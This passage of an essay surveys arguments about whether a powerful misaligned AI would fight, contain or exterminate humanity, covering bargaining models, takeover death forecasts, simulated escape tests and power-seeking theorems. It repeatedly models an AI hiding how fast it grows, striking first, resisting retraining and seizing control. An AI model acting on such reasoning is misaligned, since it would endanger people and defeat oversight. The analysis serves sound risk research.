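A contract not to attack each other would not protect the two sides, because if one broke it, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue. Smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, avoid this problem. Without enforcement, each side does best to take what it can and hand over nothing, so no exchange takes place and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages, both sides do better by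 keeping it, and each gets 3.

A gain of 2 points per deal is small next to 5,000, but deals can continue indefinitely, while a victor can seize the loser's resources only once. A thousand deals would make up the 2,000 points an AI forgoes by choosing peace over a surprise attack, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of deals. They compare this to countries that depend on each other's trade, which may make them less likely to go to war.

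Trade would also make fear of attack less likely to end the peace. Suppose the prospect of future deals raises the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to 10,000 for each side and changes nothing else in the table. The AI should then strike first only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above five in six, whereas in the original game it should attack whatever it expects people to do.

This works only if the AI expects many more deals. If it foresees a day when people will have nothing left to sell, it would lose only the deals before that day by attacking. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs with roughly human abilities. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking, although they think even some superintelligent systems would not be that powerful. Legal rights could help keep the peace with an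 AI that might lose a war, but would do little to restrain the agent that Soares and Yudkowsky describe.

### Could a fast-growing AI make a credible promise?

Wars between humans are costly too, and they still happen. A standard explanation in political science treats war as a failed bargain, and Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies it to AI. In the model, an AI and humanity are dividing a pot worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. If the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that a division both sides prefer to war exists whenever war is costly, whatever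 the odds.

The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. An AI that believes it has a 70% chance of winning will refuse anything below 0.56. People who believe they have a 60% chance will refuse anything below 0.48. These demands add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to share.

Goldstein thinks that people and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Tests measure AI abilities poorly, the weapons would be new, and no earlier war could serve as a guide. Leaders who can only imagine AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100%. The AI might know they are wrong but be unable to prove it without losing an advantage. If it showed people how it could break into a military network, they would fix the vulnerability.

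Even if both sides knew the odds, they might not be able to trust each other's promises, particularly if one of them was growing stronger. Suppose the pot is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war this year would destroy a fifth of both and leave the rest to the winner. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance next year. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44. If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 0.72 next year, leaving them at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them the entire pot this year, they would get at most 1.28 in total, so they do better by attacking now. An AI that foresees this has a reason to hide how fast it is growing, or to strike first if surprise would improve its odds.

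The AI would much rather make a deal, because it can expect only 0.16 from a war this year. It would gladly promise people a generous share of next year's pot, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. A deal would be easier if the AI grew stronger more slowly. If its chance of winning rose only from 10% to 30%, people could count on at least 0.56 next year, and an offer of slightly more than 0.88 this year would keep the peace. This is one reason Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities.

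The AI has few ways to make its promise credible. A court can enforce it only while the state behind the court is stronger than the AI. The AI could accept an off-switch, but as Goldstein points out, that is itself a bargain over power. The AI would be weaker afterwards and would have to trust people not to use the switch. It could offer to let people inspect its goals, but nobody has a reliable way to read them. The remaining option is a promise that the AI will have its own reasons to keep, perhaps because it still profits from trade or because other AIs would punish a breach. Those reasons may disappear as the AI grows more powerful, so its promises about the next month deserve more trust than its promises about the next decade.

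The agent has little reason to start a war early, since its odds of winning improve with every month that nobody attacks it. But a long peace would therefore be weak evidence of what the agent would do once it was strong.

A war that did start might be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting obvious lines, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

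All of this assumes that the AI has something to fear from people. A commenter on the forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that AI doom had always looked to them like a hurricane, a disaster nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts this limit and confines his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He reasons that a far more powerful AI would not bargain with people, just as people who step on anthills do not bargain with the ants.

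### Whether restraint would last

A single restrained agent would not be enough to keep people safe. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines several ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. In one of them, extremely powerful AIs exist, but destroying us would not serve any of their goals. They would not have to be kind, since they might care only about obscure mathematical questions, or leave for space and forget about us.

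Cappelen and colleagues doubt that things would go this way. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so the workers' goals would conflict with some people's goals from the start. They also expect the familiar conflicts over resources and control, and they doubt that the main training method, in which people give a model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, offers lasting protection. However, their definition of "destroying" humanity covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. An AI could bring about either of the last two without trying to exterminate humanity.

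Their most original objection is that if a lab built a brilliant AI that flew off into space without harming anyone, the lab would try again to build one it could use. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about the AI that escapes into the woods. Because of this selection, extermination would have to look like a poor bet to every powerful AI that anyone builds, not just the first. An argument based on what an AI could lose by attempting extermination is less vulnerable to this objection than one based on an AI's harmless interests, because an AI that people could destroy has to consider the danger whatever it wants. But the argument would fail for an AI that misjudged its chances, or for one that was about to be shut down anyway and had little to lose.

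Cappelen and colleagues also describe a future in which AIs control the Earth and people live on in a kind of wildlife refuge. As with any securely contained species, the risk of a failed extermination attempt would no longer protect them. Their survival would depend on whether the AIs were willing to keep spending resources on the refuge.

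## The case that small preferences decide

An agent that already controlled the Earth would need very little of its resources to keep a refuge for humans. Paul Christiano guesses between a billionth and a trillionth, and thinks Soares gives this too little weight. In his reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that because the agent would gain almost nothing by killing us, even a very faint preference for or against people would decide what it did.

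He applies the same fraction to humanity to show how small it is. A trillionth of our resources is about $100 a year in total. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on helping aliens if we met any, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

Soares takes the agent's gain from living people (b) to be zero, so the size of its loss from sparing them (s) hardly matters to him. Christiano thinks s is so small that only b is worth arguing about.

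### What a month's delay costs

Most of s is lost time, because the agent would have to build more slowly to keep people alive. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Even in a month, more galaxies would move out of the agent's reach.

Two works on cosmology let us estimate that loss. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that our radio signals could ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹. Those stars would fill a sphere with a radius of about 15 billion light-years at the average density the paper assumes. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), by the time the universe is 100 billion years old, some 86 billion years from now, galaxies that are now 92 million light-years away or more will be out of reach. The radius therefore shrinks by a factor of about 160. If it shrank by the same fraction each year, it would lose about 6 parts in 100 billion a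 year. The volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it would shrink three times as fast, by about one part in 5.6 billion a year or one part in 68 billion a month.

This estimate is rough and assumes that the agent's probes travel at nearly the speed of light. But it falls within Christiano's range, and it would have to be too low by a factor of almost 70 before a month's delay made the agent lose even a billionth of what it could reach.

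The agent could also choose how much to preserve. In the discussion of Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that it could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then continue. He expects the pause to last less than a year and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact might delay the agent by up to three years, which would put about half a billionth of the reachable stars out of reach. An agent with only a faint preference for keeping people alive might therefore boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters.

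All of this assumes a patient agent. An agent that valued next year's results 5% less than this year's would lose about 0.4% of the value by waiting a month, nearly 300 million times what a patient agent would lose. A faint preference for people would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt points out, though, that an impatient agent would have less reason to seize power, since much of the value would be gone by the time it had won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal.

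### Why a weaker agent might kill more people

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thinks an AI might kill us for our resources out of complete indifference, but he considers three other causes more likely.

One possible cause of extermination is war between AI systems, in which neither side could risk slowing down. Another is a weak AI's struggle to take over. It might carry out threats against people, or killing people might be its only way to ensure they were harmless. The remaining cause is a preference that has little to do with gathering resources. An AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be in too much of a hurry to wait for us, or dislike humans.

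In a war or a struggle for control, killing people could improve the agent's chance of winning, which is worth far more to it than our atoms or sunlight. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of taking control and could raise it to 80% by killing a great many people. If control is worth 100 points and failure nothing, the killing gains it 10 points. With Christiano's figures, an agent already in control would gain at most a ten-millionth of a point. The struggling agent's reason to kill is at least a hundred million times as strong, so a preference against killing that would easily restrain the agent in control might make no difference to the struggling one. Keeping AI systems weak would make them easier to stop, but it would not make their attempts to take over less violent.

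However, mass killing might not help a struggling agent. Greenblatt observes that human coups tend to kill few people, and that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needs them. He argues that in the "AI 2027" scenario, killing people at the end hardly affected the AIs' chances of taking over. Killing them earlier would have provoked a stronger response, and the AIs could have kept building up power instead. Commenters objected that a coup leader, unlike an AI, wants people to rule over. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries that live off minerals also need very few citizens.

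He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds any more than killing 30%. This is the important question for extinction, because an agent that kills to win has no reason to continue once further deaths stop helping it, and the last survivors are likely to be the hardest to reach.

### Two forecasts

Greenblatt's notes give probabilities for these possibilities, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. That motive could come from their own preferences or from somebody else who would reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive fails to keep people alive. The AIs might be impatient or locked in an industrial race, or they might never get round to acting on a minor priority, as often happens with people and organisations. That leaves a chance of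 roughly 70% that a small motive exists and is enough.

He adjusts this up a little because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead, he expects about half of all living people to die. His estimate for extinction is the 25% already mentioned.

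Greenblatt's estimates have changed. In a comment on Soares's post, someone whom others call Ryan, presumably Greenblatt, gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. That makes extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. He later cut the 50% to perhaps 20%. After publishing the notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of extinction through industrial expansion from 15% to perhaps 25%, which returns the total to about a third if his other figures stay the same.

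He attributes much of the latest change to doubt about what counts as extinction. For example, an AI might copy people's minds into a computer without asking them and let their bodies die. When a careful person's estimate changes this much, partly because of a definition, we can infer little from it except that he thinks the chance of extinction is neither negligible nor close to certain.

John Clark Levin, comparing his expectations with Greenblatt's, thinks superintelligence will probably kill either few people or almost everyone. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. His main reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it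 would exterminate them to remove the threat.

He adds that defences tend to work until they collapse. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic, for instance, but the death rate can jump once they are overwhelmed. He also compares the problem to airline accidents. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

Levin's 29% isn't comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, because it doesn't assume a takeover and it includes the zoo. Levin does estimate that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. One way to get this number is to assume that every takeover falls into his first two groups and that half of humanity dies in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. If he reached it that way, he left out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, though Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI could spare people using only a small share of its resources.

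The comparison with plane crashes is not very persuasive, because nobody chooses how many passengers die in a crash, while an agent could decide to stop killing. The point about resistance is much better. If sparing people gave them even a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the agent, its expected loss from that risk would be tens of thousands of times its loss from a month's delay. Small preferences can decide the matter only after people have lost any real ability to fight. The agent might bring that about without many deaths if it took control first and began the destructive building later, when resistance was hopeless. Levin doubts that an AI would care just enough about people to take this trouble, yet not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

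### Whether an AI would care at all

Soares replies to Christiano that b will probably be zero or effectively zero, because he thinks even slight caring is almost as hard to produce as full alignment.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares sunlight with Bernard Arnault's $77. He is answering people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is large, rather than Christiano. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and that the wanting matters far more than the wealth. He calculates that 800 gigawatts, about a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough to run every human body on the planet, so an AI that cared about us could sustain us even in a small solar system. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that keeping us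 would take few of an AI's resources, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to want to keep us.

Readers of *The Sun is big* pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. One thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another replied that this gives humans a special status they have not earned, since every earlier generation of AI models might also ask the superintelligence for a planet. A third noted that humans would only be asking to keep a planet they already have. That difference would not matter to an agent with no concern for existing owners.

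Christiano's best evidence that an AI might care about weaker creatures is that humans do. We are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to study, and he thinks we would collectively give more than a millionth of our resources to protecting such creatures' preferences. An AI that gave us less than a trillionth of its resources would be at least a million times less kind than we are. We evolved our kindness without anyone designing us for it, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for seeming kind.

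According to Christiano, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors living among allies and relatives and understanding other people through empathy. Christiano thinks this list supports the opposite conclusion, because if so many different things can make a species kinder, a mind with a different history would probably also have been shaped by some that made it kinder. He is more convinced by the counterargument that evolution shaped us mostly before we were clever, while developers keep training AI systems after they become clever. But he thinks further training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered the system's scores.

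One species is a very small sample, and nobody knows how far its lessons carry over to machines. Still, Christiano can accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care about us at all, while Soares must be nearly certain that it wouldn't to conclude that a takeover would almost surely kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. It might grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which outnumber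 all other animals.

Christiano answered that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. Soares did not accept this, but the exchange made him somewhat more likely to expect an uncontrolled AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. That future would be terrible, and Soares may well be right to fear it as much as death, but the agent would not have exterminated the species.

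Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing creatures would survive long reflection. A very capable mind might conclude that it would be kinder to create new beings who could live better on the same resources, and then have no special reason to keep us. Christiano thinks most people would find this conclusion strange and doesn't expect humans to reach it, however long they reflect. It is harder to guess what an AI would conclude after reflection.

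### A slight preference or a slight share

Even an AI that cared about us might not care in the way Christiano's argument requires. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the larder with apples. Similarly, an agent that cares slightly about people need not give them a small share of the universe, because there may always be something it would rather do with that share.

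The delay estimate implies that waiting would lose the agent one part in 68 billion of 2 × 10²¹ stars each month, which is about 30 billion stars, or roughly 11,000 every second. An agent that cared a little about humanity, but would give up at most a thousand stars for us, would wait less than a tenth of a second and then kill everyone. If it instead set aside a billionth of its stars for us, however many it had, it could wait more than five years.

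Greenblatt replied that he had the second kind of agent in mind. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of all matter would not spare us, since that goal gives it no reason to favour the beings using the matter now. But he thinks people show the other kind of caring all the time. He says even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

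The commenter was unconvinced. People are bad at adjusting their concern to the size of what is at stake, and the commenter thought a superintelligence with the same weakness would be much less capable. This is a strong objection if setting aside a fixed share is just a mistake about scale, but it may not be. Someone who refuses to kill a neighbour for his garden isn't misjudging its value, and would still refuse if the garden turned out to be larger. If training left an AI with a rule of this kind, the number of stars it could gain would not matter. But if its goals added up value across the universe, as Soares and Yudkowsky tend to expect, a faint liking for humans would count for very little.

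In the same discussion, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. By the estimate above, a ten-billionth would cover nearly seven months of delay. That is long enough to move people into shelters on his schedule, but shorter than the three years that saving the Earth might take.

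### An agent that may be under test

An agent with no concern for people might still spare them if it doubted that its victory was real. Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their own AIs could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and could offer resources to those that behave kindly. An agent that seems to have won could not rule out being in one of these simulations.

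Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that it is being tested, and that if it is, killing people would forfeit a reward worth a fraction r of what a real victory would bring. It should spare people if q × r is greater than the fraction it loses by sparing them. For a month's delay, that loss is one part in 68 billion. If the reward is a thousandth of a real victory, the agent should spare people whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above about one in 68 million. Christiano believes humans would offer rewards on this scale, because we would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

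The AI's own developers could run a cruder version of this test by staging a chance to escape and shutting down any system that took it. The possibility of such a test might restrain an agent early on. But developers could not easily fake a conquered planet, so after years in charge, an agent would be restrained only if it took seriously the idea that its whole world was a simulation.

Greenblatt includes simulations among several kinds of trade that might protect us. Aliens that the AI met later, or distant civilisations that it never met but could reason about, might reward it for having kept humans alive. He gives a 75% chance that some kind of trade would make sparing people worth a ten-billionth of an AI's resources, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers it more for a different outcome. If this were independent of his 35% chance that AIs themselves care about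 us, the chance that an AI had at least one of these motives would be about 84%. But he accepts that the two are linked, because both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds, and a positive link makes the combined chance lower.

The argument makes the large assumption that nobody would offer the AI more to treat us differently. One commenter compared it to Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God because the possible reward is so great, and noted that there may be several gods who want different things. A simulator might reward the AI for keeping us frozen, or for putting us in a zoo for someone else's entertainment. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for us as death. Soares doubts that enough simulators would bid for humans, since they could spend their resources on countless other things. Habryka adds that humans could make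 such an offer only if they had some chance of keeping control of their own AIs, so the argument gets weaker as alignment gets harder.

The agent would also have to think of all this before it killed anyone, and it would have to give up little by sparing people at that moment. If an agent still fighting for control could gain a tenth of the value of victory by killing people, it would not spare them for a reward worth a thousandth of victory, even if it were certain it was being tested.

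## The case that unknown goals do not support a prediction

Soares assumes that the agent wants ever more resources, and Christiano guesses how much it might care about people. Some philosophers instead ask what we could predict if we knew nothing about the agent's goals except that it pursues them rationally. If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is true, we could predict a good deal, because agents with almost any goal would tend to seek resources and guard against threats. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine this thesis and finds that we could predict much less.

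### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, which might want to calculate the digits of pi or to put the Nike logo on the Moon. He lists all the complete ways things could turn out, which he calls worlds. A set of desires gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each world is if Sia performs A:

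EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

This is the same expected value calculation as before, with desires in place of points. Sia knows its own desires, but we do not, so Gallow assigns our probabilities to all the desires it could have. He imposes three conditions. First, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Second, we think a world is as likely to exceed that expected level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, learning how much Sia likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes another.

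Sia can care about its own actions as well as their results. If it loves calculating pi, for example, it might not want to stop to take people apart for their atoms.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts that have different expected consequences. If it could only exterminate people or coexist with them, the chance of extermination would be 50%. Gallow also proves that with n options, the chance of each is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, each therefore has a chance of at least 25%, so none can have a chance above 50%.

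These figures are high mostly because the list is short. If the three options were extermination, gardening and dancing, each would also have at least a 25% chance. With eleven options, the guaranteed minimum falls below one in a thousand.

### Acts that leave less to chance

Gallow does find some biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. To derive it, he adds the assumption that our uncertainty about D(W) follows the same bell curve for every world. The spread of our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is then proportional to a quantity he calls the act's magnitude:

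‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The magnitude is 1 if Sia knows which world the act would bring about, and it falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. An act with one certain result could be wonderful or terrible according to Sia's goals. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over good and bad ones, so it will probably be near the middle. Similarly, a single die is far more likely to show a six than eight dice are to average six. The best and worst options on a list are therefore more often ones with a high magnitude.

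Suppose Sia can attempt extermination with a 50% chance of success, attempt containment with a 70% chance, or coexist with people. Suppose also that each success and each failure leads to just one world. The results then depend on how many futures coexistence could lead to:

| Option | Probabilities of its outcomes | Magnitude | Chance Sia chooses it if coexistence has one outcome | Chance if coexistence has eight |
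|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | 50%, 50% | 0.71 | 31% | 35% |
| Containment | 70%, 30% | 0.76 | 32% | 37% |
| Coexistence | 100%, or eight of 12.5% | 1, or 0.35 | 36% | 28% |

If Sia knows exactly how coexistence would turn out, the bias counts against the gamble on extermination. But coexistence means sharing the world with billions of people who make their own plans and may build other AIs. If coexistence could lead to eight different futures, it leaves more to chance than an attempt at extermination does, and the bias favors the attempt.

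Gallow is wary of the idea that a world without people would be more predictable. Even if it were, the attempt to exterminate them might not be, because its outcome would depend on how people responded. If success and failure could each lead to four equally likely futures, the attempt would have eight possible outcomes, as many as coexistence, and would lose its advantage.

The bias also does not depend on whether the attempt is likely to succeed. An attempt with a 90% chance of success has a magnitude of about 0.91, and so does one with a 10% chance, because Sia can be fairly sure of the outcome in both cases. Random desires are as likely to favour failure as success, so the agent's own destruction does not count as a bad result in the model. In the break-even formula, by contrast, the low value of failure was the main deterrent.

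### Keeping desires and keeping choices

In Gallow's model, Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and will certainly choose *a* if it lets its desires change. If it keeps its desires, it will choose whichever it now prefers. Sia therefore compares one world in which its desires have changed with the better of two in which they haven't. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

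This bias matters for extermination because people who coexist with an AI may want to retrain it. Suppose coexistence ends in retraining and leads to *a*, while containment and extermination are both certain to work and leave Sia free to choose *a* or *b*. If each of the five possible worlds is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it has a 20% chance of choosing coexistence, 40% of choosing containment and 40% of choosing extermination. If people would leave its desires alone, there are six possible worlds and each option has a one in three chance.

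Sia's wish to preserve its desires gives it a reason to stop people from retraining it, but no reason to kill them rather than contain them. Gallow adds that people might threaten some of Sia's desires and help with others, so even the case against coexistence depends on what Sia desires.

Lastly, he finds that Sia tends to keep later choices open. In his example, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes, there are ten plans, and nine of them begin by waiting. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

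Extermination closes off choices that coexistence and containment leave open, which seems to favour delay. Suppose Sia can exterminate people in any one of the next ten years or never do so. If each of these eleven plans is equally likely to be the best, the chance that Sia acts this year is about 9%. But the chance that it acts at some point is about 91%, because ten of the eleven plans include extermination.

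That figure comes from treating "never" as a single plan. If Sia could spend its time in 90 ways without ever exterminating anyone, there would be 100 plans, only 10 of which include extermination, and the chance of extermination would fall to 10%. Dividing the extermination plans more finely would raise it again. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over the decisions Sia might face, and this example shows how much the result depends on the way they are spread.

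A bias towards later choices is also different from a wish to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, so Sia is much more likely to begin by playing. Sia favours acts that might lead to more choices, even if they might also kill it. We therefore cannot assume that this bias would keep Sia from attempting extermination when the attempt would put Sia itself at risk.

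It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would give Sia more choices. People might prevent some of its choices by shutting it down, but Gallow points out that other agents also force decisions on us, so Sia could face fewer choices in a world without people. He concludes that his three biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. A bias can make one act more likely than another even if both are unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

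### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI agents would tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of the best-known results. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) model a universe divided into regions. They prove that an agent that is indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever it can gain by using them elsewhere, and that an agent with a limited concern for the region will do the same if the gain outweighs that concern. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They take a set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way. If, after relabelling, one state leads to all the options that another does and more, then it is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the other. Shutdown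 is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so in most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding it.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports the fear of a takeover. The regional theorem describes what an agent will do if it cares little about the region where people live. He compares this with his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. But the argument for catastrophe is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including some that do care about people. The model takes the weight the agent gives each region as an input. If designers gave the human region a large weight, the same theorem implies that the agent would take resources from elsewhere and bring them to us.

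He says this would be simple for designers to do. It is simple in the model, where the weight is a number, but Soares would deny that it is simple in a real AI. The theorem does not settle this disagreement because it takes the weights as given.

Thorstad's objection to the theorem about shuffled rewards is more damaging. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going in. If real agents would behave this way, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. The count of Sia's plans had the same problem, because the chance of extermination depended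 on how finely we divided the alternatives.

Another problem is that shuffling an agent's rewards gives a different agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, many more shuffles would favour a crime. But the number of such shuffles doesn't make him more likely to commit one. That number would matter only if a slightly different upbringing could have given him the shuffled values, which he thinks is implausible. Likewise, the number of shuffles for an AI would matter only if errors in training could shuffle its values, and the theorem does not address whether they could.

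He also objects that the theorems treat the agent as a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity but modeled with simple tools that psychologists consider inadequate even for human thinking. The models also leave out any understanding of right and wrong, or any motive to act on it. The objection about motive is the stronger of the two. A very sophisticated agent could still have a simple goal, but if it also wanted to do right, that goal would compete with a takeover.

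Even if an agent did avoid shutdown, it would not have to seize the world to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but Thorstad points out that they do not prove it.

### When power can rank an agent's options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that these theorems were meant to capture. He defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. In his simplest version, an agent has more power in situation X than in situation Y if in X it could bring about every set of probabilities that it could in Y, and some others.

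Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about the agent's goals than Gallow does. He assumes that no outcome starts with an advantage, that no set of goals is impossible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Under these assumptions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X would let the agent pursue any goal a little more effectively, the agent is practically certain to choose X and would run at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power may come close to having this effect.

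He also tries looser definitions, which compare how wide a range of results an agent can bring about, regardless of what those results are. Under one of these definitions, an agent with random goals is again more likely to choose the more powerful position.

But most real choices give an agent some abilities at the expense of others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the first kind, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others with a one in twelve chance.

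An agent that would be perfectly happy with nine of the ten outcomes and hates the tenth should rule out the tenth. This gives it an expected value of 1, compared with about 0.92 if it raised the chance of an outcome it likes. An agent that values only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance, which gives it an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.11 if it ruled out one of the others. We cannot say which kind of influence is more powerful until we know how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

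Whether an agent should attempt extermination depends partly on how many futures it would find acceptable. If it is happy with almost any future in which it survives, a safe peace is worth nearly as much as victory, and even a small chance of being destroyed should deter it. If it finds only a few futures acceptable and peace leads to none of them, it should attack even with a very poor chance of winning. Both agents may have goals that we would call alien, so we can't predict whether an agent would choose extermination just from knowing that its goals are alien.

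Tarsney expects power to be a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best possible situation for any agent that maximises expected value, whatever it wants, and coming close is almost as good. He therefore expects most such agents to find it tempting, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks the argument may be of relatively little use in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for anything like absolute power and trying to seize it is dangerous.

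This partly supports Soares and Yudkowsky, because the agent they describe is so capable that it could realistically gain near-total power. Their argument also relies much more on that capability than on the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking, so a weaker agent with the same goals might leave us alone.

### From seeking power to killing

An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way, and humanity would presumably not give way to an agent that wanted the whole Earth.

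Even then, the agent need not kill anyone. Tarsney lists several reasons why a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic, and they correspond closely to control, by-product extinction and an extermination project. People might lose their power, which could itself be a catastrophe. The agent might use its new power to turn the solar system into paperclips. Or it might wipe people out or enslave them so that they could never threaten it. Enslavement is a form of containment, so extermination is only one of the possibilities he lists.

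Tarsney does not say whether an agent would do better to enslave people or to wipe them out, but his simplest definition of power implies that secure containment gives an agent more power than extermination. Extinction is probably irreversible and containment is not, so an agent that contained people could still do everything it could do after exterminating them, and could also choose a future with people in it. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose containment.

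This is exactly true only if people could never escape, guarding them used no resources, and the agent lost nothing by delaying extermination. If guarding them took even a little energy, some futures would be slightly easier to reach without people, and the definition could no longer rank the two options. The decision would then depend on the size of these burdens, which Soares and Christiano have already debated. Either way, an agent's power-seeking is not in itself a reason to expect it to kill people rather than contain them.

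Thorstad thinks the formal and informal arguments he examines fail to show that, because power is useful to agents, agents would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. A prediction of extermination needs the further claim that agents would kill everyone, either after disempowering them or as a way of doing so.

### Models that leave out the danger

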